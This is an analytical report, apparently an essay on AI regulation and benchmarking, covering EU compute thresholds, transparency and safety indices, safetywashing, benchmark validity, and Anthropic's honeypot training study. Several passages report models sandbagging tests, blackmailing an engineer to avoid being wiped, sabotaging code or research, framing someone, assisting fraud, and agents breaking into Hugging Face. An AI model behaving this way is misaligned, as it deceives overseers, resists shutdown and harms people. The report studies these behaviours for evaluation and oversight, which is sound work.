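| All of this, plus writing the answers it threw away | 10.8 × 10^24 |

The Commission wants companies to count the discarded answers, which puts this model over the threshold. But it lets them leave out the computing used to produce synthetic data that anyone can access. Read literally, this means the company could get back down to 9.6 × 10^24 by publishing all 6 trillion tokens. Companies can also leave out the computing that trained a "parent" model. A lab could train a very large model, teach a smaller one to imitate it, and count only the computing used for the smaller one, which might be much more capable than its total suggests.

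The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the most operations each chip can do per second, and U is the share of that maximum actually achieved. If 10,000 chips run for 26 days at 40 percent of a maximum of 10^15 operations per second, the total is again about 9 × 10^24 operations. At 45 percent, it would be 10.1 × 10^24, so a modest error in U can put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 threshold.

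The Commission accepts an estimate if the company believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used as much as 11.7 × 10^24. The allowance is reasonable because companies have to make the first estimate before training starts, but it makes the 10^25 threshold somewhat imprecise.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal compute threshold. For a systemic-risk model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, this lowers the limit from 2 × 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24. A lab that keeps its training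 compute secret can therefore leave its customers with a stricter limit, which gives some of them a reason to press for disclosure.

### Has anyone found models bunched below the line?

If companies were limiting their training to stay out of the systemic-risk class, unusually many models would fall just below 10^25 operations and few just above, much as the recorded ambulance response times clustered just under eight minutes. No published study appears to have found this pattern.

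The leading labs have little reason to stay below the line, because they would have to sell a much weaker model, which would probably cost them more than complying. Bunching just below the line is more likely among smaller companies whose models would have ended up near it anyway. It should be even rarer around the $500 million revenue test, because few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework.

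The lack of a finding isn't strong evidence against bunching, because outsiders don't have the training compute figures. When the Commission published its guidelines, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether more than a third of these models were above the threshold.

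Rough estimates would also hide a real spike just below the line. If ten companies all stopped at 9 × 10^24 and outside estimates could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the ten models would appear scattered between 4.5 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25. Researchers can't assume that the missing figures are typical either, since a company near the line has the most reason not to disclose its figure.

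The Commission is better placed to check whether models cluster just below the training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Companies must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and give their estimate to two significant figures. But companies below the threshold don't have to notify it, so the Commission would have to request their documentation. Even a clear cluster wouldn't show whether companies had used less compute or had chosen assumptions that produced a lower estimate.

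### Arguing that a model falls outside a definition

A company whose model crossed the 10^25 threshold can argue to the Commission that the model isn't among the most advanced. It has to supply evidence, which can include actual or forecast benchmark results. Its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards.

This procedure reverses the usual incentive by making a low benchmark score useful to the developer. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the Commission, cites work showing that developers can make a model deliberately underperform on tests, known as sandbagging. A company could also lower its model's score by testing it with a poor harness. The Commission would need to run its own tests to notice either.

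The best-documented dispute over a definition concerns SB 53, a California law that has required OpenAI to follow its own Preparedness Framework since January 2026. In February, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as the first to reach the framework's "High" level for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards guard against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

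*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI said the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's system card.

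The evidence about autonomy was weak. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure it and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* promotes the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks", but this doesn't settle how autonomous it is, because a user can steer it while it works.

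OpenAI also treated uncertainty about hacking and autonomy differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level for hacking, but applied that label as a precaution. It also had no definitive test of autonomy, but in that case it concluded that the safeguards weren't necessary. Either approach is defensible, but using both for the same model makes the autonomy decision look convenient for OpenAI.

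California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the dispute doesn't show how a court would read the framework. But SB 53 let the Midas Project accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, when a year earlier it could only have accused the company of breaking a promise. The law may also encourage labs to make vaguer promises, since a company is less likely to violate a framework that commits it to very little. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the law's minimum standard low because companies can choose their own plan and change it when they need to.

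Johnston and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode made a similar argument in July, while OpenAI was dealing with its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026), they argued that an internal model seemed to meet the framework's definition of "Critical" hacking ability. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra met that definition. Public criticism may have made the company more willing to apply the label, but its new test results are enough to explain the decision.

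### Three editions of a transparency score

Outside scorecards have no legal force, so they depend on embarrassment and competition to influence labs. The best known for disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers from Stanford and other universities. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they have made public, such as where their training data came from, how much computing they used and how they enforce their rules for users. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) stated that they wanted companies to share more, so the index was meant from the start to increase disclosure as well as measure it.

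| Edition | Companies | Questions | Source of the answers | Average | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Original 100 | Companies wrote reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised | Seven companies wrote reports, and researchers searched for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is the clearest sign that a scorecard changed disclosure. The researchers asked each company for a report answering the questions, and companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions. Every company that had been in the first edition disclosed at least some. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, the new information earned about half their points. Several companies revealed their training compute for the first time. The companies probably would not have written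 these reports, in this format and in those months, without the index.

The new information varied in value. Some companies earned points by explaining that they didn't use human workers to create training data, which is useful to know but easy to disclose. The researchers were also grading a programme they had designed, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) credits it only "in tandem with other interventions". Companies may have been preparing for transparency rules that governments were drafting at the time.

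The gains didn't last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral lost 37 points in a year, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025, but it too stopped disclosing some information. In 2024 it reported using 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model and how much energy this took, but in 2025 it reported neither.

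However, the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates how much disclosure declined. The researchers scored several companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 points each. Without those two, the 2025 average would have been about 45.5, so they account for nearly five points of the 17-point drop. The researchers also rewrote the questions, adding more about how companies acquire data and monitor use. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could have lost points because the new questions covered matters it had never discussed.

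Scores may also depend on who writes the report, because a company can point out every relevant document, while a researcher may miss some. Mistral wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so part of its 37-point fall may come from this, though Anthropic also stopped writing one and lost only 5 points. Meta and OpenAI wrote reports in 2025 and their scores still fell sharply, so the revised questions or real secrecy must explain their losses. The strongest evidence of real secrecy is a company withholding a figure it used to publish, as AI21 Labs did, because no change in the scoring can explain that.

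The companies' ranks may help explain why the index has limited influence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers and auditors may ask where a model's data came from. Law schools lost applicants when they fell in their ranking, but consumers are unlikely to leave a popular chatbot because its maker hides its energy use.

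No company in the 2025 edition adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Readers need that information more than any other to spot inflated benchmark scores.

The index may have had more influence through legislation. Wan and colleagues write that policymakers incorporated the first edition into the AI Act's transparency requirements. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher in 2025 than those that didn't, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign. The 2025 scores also came before SB 53 took effect and before the Commission could impose fines. A later edition that scored the same companies on the same questions would provide the missing before-and-after comparison.

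### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asks outside experts to grade companies' safety practices. In the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic got the highest grade of the seven companies, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that few grades in the December edition, which covered eight companies, were above a C.

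The July 2026 edition of the index covered nine companies. Seven reviewers used 37 indicators and relied mainly on public documents, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's summary of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows that no company scored above D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI, and that six failed. The best grade for sharing information was a B+.

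These grades are even harder to compare over time than the transparency scores. The institute used five indicators for information sharing in 2025 and ten in 2026, and it changed the number in the other categories too. The grades also depend on the reviewers' opinions, so a stricter panel could lower them even if no company changed its behaviour.

Five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey, which is the clearest response so far and gave the reviewers information they might not otherwise have had. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer. Safeguards or publications that a lab introduced because of a poor grade are much harder to find. The 2026 report found that companies were retreating from earlier pledges after a year of bad grades. This suggests that the index puts only weak pressure on them, though they might have retreated further without it.

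### How capability gains can pass for safety gains

Better safety scores can also mislead even when every figure is correct. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They gave each of dozens of models a general capability score based on its results on ordinary capability tests, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it. On many safety benchmarks, scores followed general capability closely and also rose with the amount of computing used in training.

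Models can score higher on some safety tests just by becoming more capable. For example, a model that knows more will usually do better on a benchmark that checks whether it repeats common misconceptions, even if nobody tried to make it more honest. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such a capability improvement as progress on safety.

For instance, suppose that across many models the typical safety score is:

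expected safety score = 40 + 0.5 × general capability score

Suppose a lab's old model scores 40 on capability and 60 on safety, which is typical for a model that capable. Its new model scores 60 on capability and 71 on safety. The lab can truthfully announce an 11-point improvement in safety, but a typical model with the new capability score would score 70 on safety, so the lab's safety work could account for only one point of the gain.

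The other ten points may still benefit users, since a model that makes fewer false statements is safer to rely on, whatever the reason. But they would be misleading as evidence that the lab had spent more on safety or found a better method. The calculation may also overstate how many of the ten points come from capability, because labs that train more capable models may also do more safety work on them. Comparing two versions of the same model, with and without a particular kind of safety training, would separate the effects of capability and safety work much better.

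Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers choose goals they can measure separately from general capability. That would make safetywashing harder, but applying the recommendation too strictly could discourage useful work. Some safety problems may become easier as models become more capable, and they would still be worth solving.

Eriksson and colleagues, who later reviewed about 110 studies of flaws in benchmarks, treat the correlation as a reason to doubt whether safety benchmarks measure what their names suggest. They also warn regulators against trusting benchmarks too much, while the AI Act is giving benchmarks a growing role.

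The EU has particular reason to worry because its law treats training compute above 10^25 operations as a sign of danger. If safety scores also rise with compute, the extra training that pushes a model past that threshold may improve the results its maker shows to regulators. Both signals can be correct, since a model may become more truthful and better at hacking at the same time. But a regulator who sees only the safety scores could mistake the most dangerous models for the safest.

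## Is it bad if benchmarks steer research, and can measures be kept informative?

Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to choose goals they can measure separately from general capability. They assumed that a well-chosen benchmark can steer research in a useful direction, and the history of AI supports that assumption. Until the late 1980s, the field had few shared tests, and even its funders had trouble telling whether the research was making progress.

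### How a speech contest settled an argument

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, reconstruct this history from interviews, archives and publication counts. For decades DARPA, the American military's research agency, gave large grants with few conditions to a few elite AI groups. Some of its managers lacked the expertise to assess the work and relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" during grantees' presentations.

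In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed a speech recognition contest. Researchers would compete to transcribe the most words correctly from recordings their programs had never processed. The winner would get the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. One followed rules about language, and the other used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from examples. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but the statistical entry won narrowly that year and easily the next.

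Counting correct words is a crude measure of speech recognition because trivial words count as much as crucial ones. But it let researchers compare two approaches whose supporters had argued for years without settling anything. It also gave them a problem they could make steady progress on, which debates about the nature of intelligence had not done.

Something similar happened in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to label photographs from a collection called ImageNet, beating every other kind of algorithm by more than 10 percentage points. Its design was nearly identical to that of a 1989 network, but it was much larger and its makers trained it on graphics chips. The researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and thinks that without such benchmarks researchers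 might have taken many more years to accept it. That is one person's judgement, but the speech contest also made an unfashionable method respectable.

### Why rankings can be right when scores are wrong

Statisticians traditionally recommend locking test data away, because a researcher who keeps checking models against the same questions may end up fitting the models to those questions. Machine-learning researchers instead put their tests on the internet and used them constantly. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He accepts the usual criticisms, including that people game benchmarks, but argues that they worked because the ranking of models often carries over to other data even when the scores don't.

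When researchers collected new test photographs for ImageNet by the original method, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, made a much bigger change by building a collection of the same size, with 1,000 images in each of 1,000 categories, but with categories unrelated to ImageNet's. They picked the images by their web captions, and nobody checked the labels. They then trained six well-known network designs on it from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to one published in 2022, with the same amount of tuning for each. The best got about 50 percent of the images right, compared with about 85 percent on ImageNet. Yet the six designs ranked in the same order on both collections, and their relative improvements over AlexNet were similar.

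This is rare evidence about what would have happened with a different benchmark. Researchers choosing between these six designs would have picked the same winner with either collection, so ImageNet's peculiarities, such as its 147 categories of dog, apparently mattered little. But the experiment can't show whether researchers working with ImageNot would have invented the same designs. It also doesn't show how completely different methods would have fared, because all six designs are neural networks.

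Score inflation does less harm if it doesn't change the rankings. Suppose training for a test adds ten points to every model's score. The scores then exaggerate progress, but a customer can still find the best model. The rankings change only if some developers train for the test more than others.

Unequal preparation is a serious problem with language models, because developers train them on different and often secret collections of text. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, dealt with it by giving every model the same practice. They took 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's practice questions before testing it. They then measured how well the benchmarks agreed with one another, using a statistic called Kendall's τ:

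τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Without the practice, two benchmarks put an average of about 76 percent of pairs of models in the same order, ignoring ties (τ = 0.52). With the practice, this rose to about 88 percent (τ = 0.76). Equal preparation halved the disagreement, which suggests that many of the models' apparent strengths and weaknesses came from what they had happened to practise.

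The method is expensive. It required 1,464 fine-tuned models, each the best of three training runs, and none had more than 14 billion parameters. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no practice questions, but it still involves training the models, and outsiders can't train a commercial model unless its developer allows it. Testing models after equal practice also measures how good they could become, while most customers want to know how good a model is when they buy it.

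### What the field stopped exploring

Koch and Peterson's history also contains a case against letting benchmarks steer research. After 2013, research on neural networks grew rapidly while the number of papers on rival methods stayed flat, so the rivals' share of the field shrank. Some of those methods were easier to interpret or needed less data. Papers used to include learning curves, which plot a method's accuracy against the number of examples it has learned from. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced them, so a researcher whose method learns from fewer examples has a harder time showing why that matters.

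Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks encourage caution, because the safest way to publish a record score is to slightly improve the current leader. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that the field came to depend more on benchmarks because neural networks are opaque, which made them harder to judge by other means, such as peer review.

But benchmarks were only part of the cause. Koch and Peterson also blame the technology companies that took over much of the research. These companies had plenty of data and chips, and they preferred the predictable gains from larger models. Neural networks may also have displaced their rivals simply because they worked better. Benchmarks don't always protect the dominant method, since the 1987 contest had weakened an earlier orthodoxy. We don't know whether the field lost much by narrowing, because nobody tested what the neglected methods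 would have achieved with the same money.

### Does a score mean what its name suggests?

A benchmark can rank models consistently and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what such claims require. If the test photographs are a large random sample and the model hasn't trained on them, its score is a good estimate of how it would do on more photographs from the same source. Concluding that the field is getting better at recognising images in general also requires showing that the results carry over to other collections and that the tasks adequately represent what people mean by recognising images. ImageNot supports the claim that progress carries over, but it can't show what recognising images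 ought to include.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the review of 445 language-model benchmarks mentioned at the start of this report. The team began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, narrowed them down with keywords and an AI filter, and had 29 experts read the remaining papers. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. One benchmark, for example, borrows questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's success on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

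Only 16 percent of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of a benchmark's 500 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of the work the benchmark is meant to represent, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, so a one-point lead over another model may well be luck. The review's own percentages are also approximate, because when two experts read the same paper, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

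Eriksson and colleagues, the European Commission researchers who reviewed benchmark flaws, describe a model that scored well by using a shortcut. It detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but it had learned to look for the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20 percent. Eriksson and colleagues also cite a comparison of medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed from AI, which found no benchmarks for the tasks clinicians wanted most urgently. This is more worrying than a bad benchmark, because researchers who follow leaderboards will never work on those tasks.

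The review can't show how common such failures are, because Eriksson and colleagues deliberately collected papers that criticise benchmarks. A missing benchmark also doesn't prove that research is missing. But the medical comparison is good evidence that the supply of tests doesn't follow the need for them.

### Checkable work and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and its performance on open-ended ones. One would expect such a gap if benchmarks steer research, because it is much easier to write a benchmark for problems with definite answers.

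Mathematics is the most impressive example on the verifiable side. Labs have competed on maths benchmarks for years, and in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). No model could have memorised the proof, because none was known. Whatever harm benchmarks do, AI can still make enormous real gains in a field where it is heavily tested.

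Benchmarks may not have caused those gains, however. Computers can check many mathematical answers, which makes it easy both to write a benchmark and to train a model by rewarding its correct attempts. Labs could have trained models this way even if nobody had published a maths leaderboard. The chasm may have a similar explanation. Open-ended work may lag because labs don't know how to reward it, and the same difficulty would explain why it has few good benchmarks. To test whether benchmarks have an effect of their own, researchers would need to compare checkable fields that have famous benchmarks with checkable fields that don't.

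### Secret questions and new questions

Hiding the questions is the most direct way to stop models from memorising them. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's questions private while publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The publisher of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, similarly keeps the questions private but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

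There is good evidence that keeping tests secret solves a real problem. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. The evidence that secrecy changes how developers spend their effort is mostly theoretical. Truong and colleagues review economic models in which hiding part of a test reduces gaming, but the result depends on what each side knows, and openness can be better if developers would respond by making real improvements. Outsiders also have less reason to trust a secret test when the same company writes it, ranks the models and sells services to their makers. Secrecy doesn't stop a lab from practising on imitations of the test either, as with coding benchmarks.

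Another option is to replace the questions regularly, as ARC Prize does with each version of ARC-AGI. New tests can reveal problems that old ones miss. A year after Anthropic reported that models would blackmail people in test scenarios, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. But scores on the old and new tests can't be compared unless some models are run on both, because a lower score on the new test could mean a worse model or harder questions.

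Some researchers have tried to automate the process with dynamic benchmarks, alternating between training models and collecting new questions that they get wrong. In theory, the test gets harder as the models improve. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof by Hardt's group that progress can stall after a few rounds. So continuing to collect hard questions doesn't guarantee that models will keep improving.

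### More tests, fewer attempts and fixed conditions

Using many benchmarks makes narrow preparation less worthwhile, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of homework and cheating suggested. Comparing scores across benchmarks also helps show what each one measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows two checks from psychology. For maths benchmarks, convergent validity means that their scores rise and fall together, and discriminant validity means that those scores can be distinguished from scores on benchmarks for other abilities. If maths scores follow reading scores as closely as they follow one another, the maths benchmarks may be measuring general ability or familiarity with exams.

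But when many tests are combined into one ranking, the order of two models can depend on which others are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three benchmarks, and the overall ranking adds up each model's places, with the lowest total winning. A places 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4, and B places 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 5. Then two weak models enter, finishing last on the first two benchmarks but between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt's essay explains that the more varied the tasks, the more sensitive such a ranking becomes to irrelevant changes. A lab could exploit this by choosing which other models to include in its comparison. Publishing the separate scores avoids the problem, but then readers have to decide which ones matter.

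Limiting how often labs can submit models to Arena reduces the advantage they could gain by luck from testing many versions. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, instead gives entrants feedback on one set of questions and ranks them at the end on a hidden set. Strict submission limits would deprive labs of useful feedback and may not always be necessary. ImageNet's rankings held up after years of unrestricted use, and the researchers who rebuilt its test attributed the lower scores on the new version to slightly harder photographs rather than to overuse of the old ones. Limits look most useful where scores are noisy and a narrow lead attracts a lot of publicity.

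Fixed reporting conditions take less effort. A lab could state which harness it used, how many versions it tried, how uncertain the result is, and how much of the test was in the model's training data, but few do. Eriksson and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which only nine of 30 models came with any report of that overlap, and only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with the code to reproduce their results. This reporting wouldn't change how a lab trains its models, but it would let readers discount a score. The ARC-AGI-3 dispute showed that requiring the same conditions for everyone has limits, because identical software can suit one company's model much better than another's.

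### Training for the test at Anthropic

Audit tests can detect score inflation whatever its cause, as the retested school districts showed. The clearest AI example comes from Anthropic's safety research. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in "honeypots", fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, a model with access to company email finds out that an engineer who is about to wipe it is having an affair, and it can blackmail him to try to prevent this. Other scenarios gave it the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time.

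The researchers first trained directly for the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted temptation. Training on these helped surprisingly little. It helped much more when they prompted the model to reason about its values as it wrote the example responses, then removed the prompt before training. They also trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These are quite different from the test because the model isn't tempted itself and has no tools to act with.

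| Training data | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, model resists and reasons about its values | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two methods look equally good on the honeypots alone, except that the advice needed only about one twenty-eighth as much text. They differed on a broader automated audit of Claude's behaviour, which was not part of the training. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Direct training inflated a safety score, and they call it risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect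 without reducing it much.

Anthropic had already trained two models it released, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model without that training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Still, Anthropic plainly admitted to training commercial models for a particular test, and such admissions are hard to find for ordinary capability benchmarks.

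The experiment doesn't prove that the subject of the advice made the difference. Claude had also rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour in the honeypots was 19 percent, nearly as high as with no extra training. Claude didn't rewrite the responses to the honeypot-like scenarios in this way, so the rewriting may explain part of the advantage on the audit too.

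Anthropic also wrote the test, the audit and the constitution, so the training may have taught the model the particular values that the audit measures. An audit can also become a target without anyone training on it, if researchers try many training sets and keep the one that scores best, much as Meta could pick the best of 27 versions on Arena. An outside group with its own scenarios could check for both problems.

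Even so, the original test steered Anthropic well in the end. Poor results on it helped persuade the company to overhaul its safety training. The first fix was narrow, but the researchers found a better one because they had a second test and took its results seriously.

### When the lab writes the definition

Most of these remedies work only if the lab can't change what counts as success. If the lab decides that itself, it can see the test questions even when they are kept secret from everyone else. It can also run as many private attempts as it likes before announcing anything, whatever limit a public leaderboard sets. Replacing tests regularly lets it drop one that is going badly, and using many measures gives it more results to choose from. Fixed reporting conditions help only if the lab has to set them before it knows the results.

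Audit tests have a different problem in that they require a shared definition of what is being tested. Outsiders can design a second test for blackmail because people broadly agree on what blackmail is, but OpenAI's announcement of a "research intern" in October 2025 was too vague for them to design one. If an outsider's test had produced a bad result, OpenAI could reasonably have replied that it meant a different sort of intern.

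Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers start with a precise definition, including what it leaves out. For a lab's own goals, when the definition is written matters as much as how precise it is. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and its September 2026 wording is specific enough to start from. An independent group could write research tasks to fit that wording now, agree on a pass mark and a level of human help with OpenAI, and keep the tasks secret until the company says it has succeeded. OpenAI could still change its goal in the meantime, but everyone would see the change.
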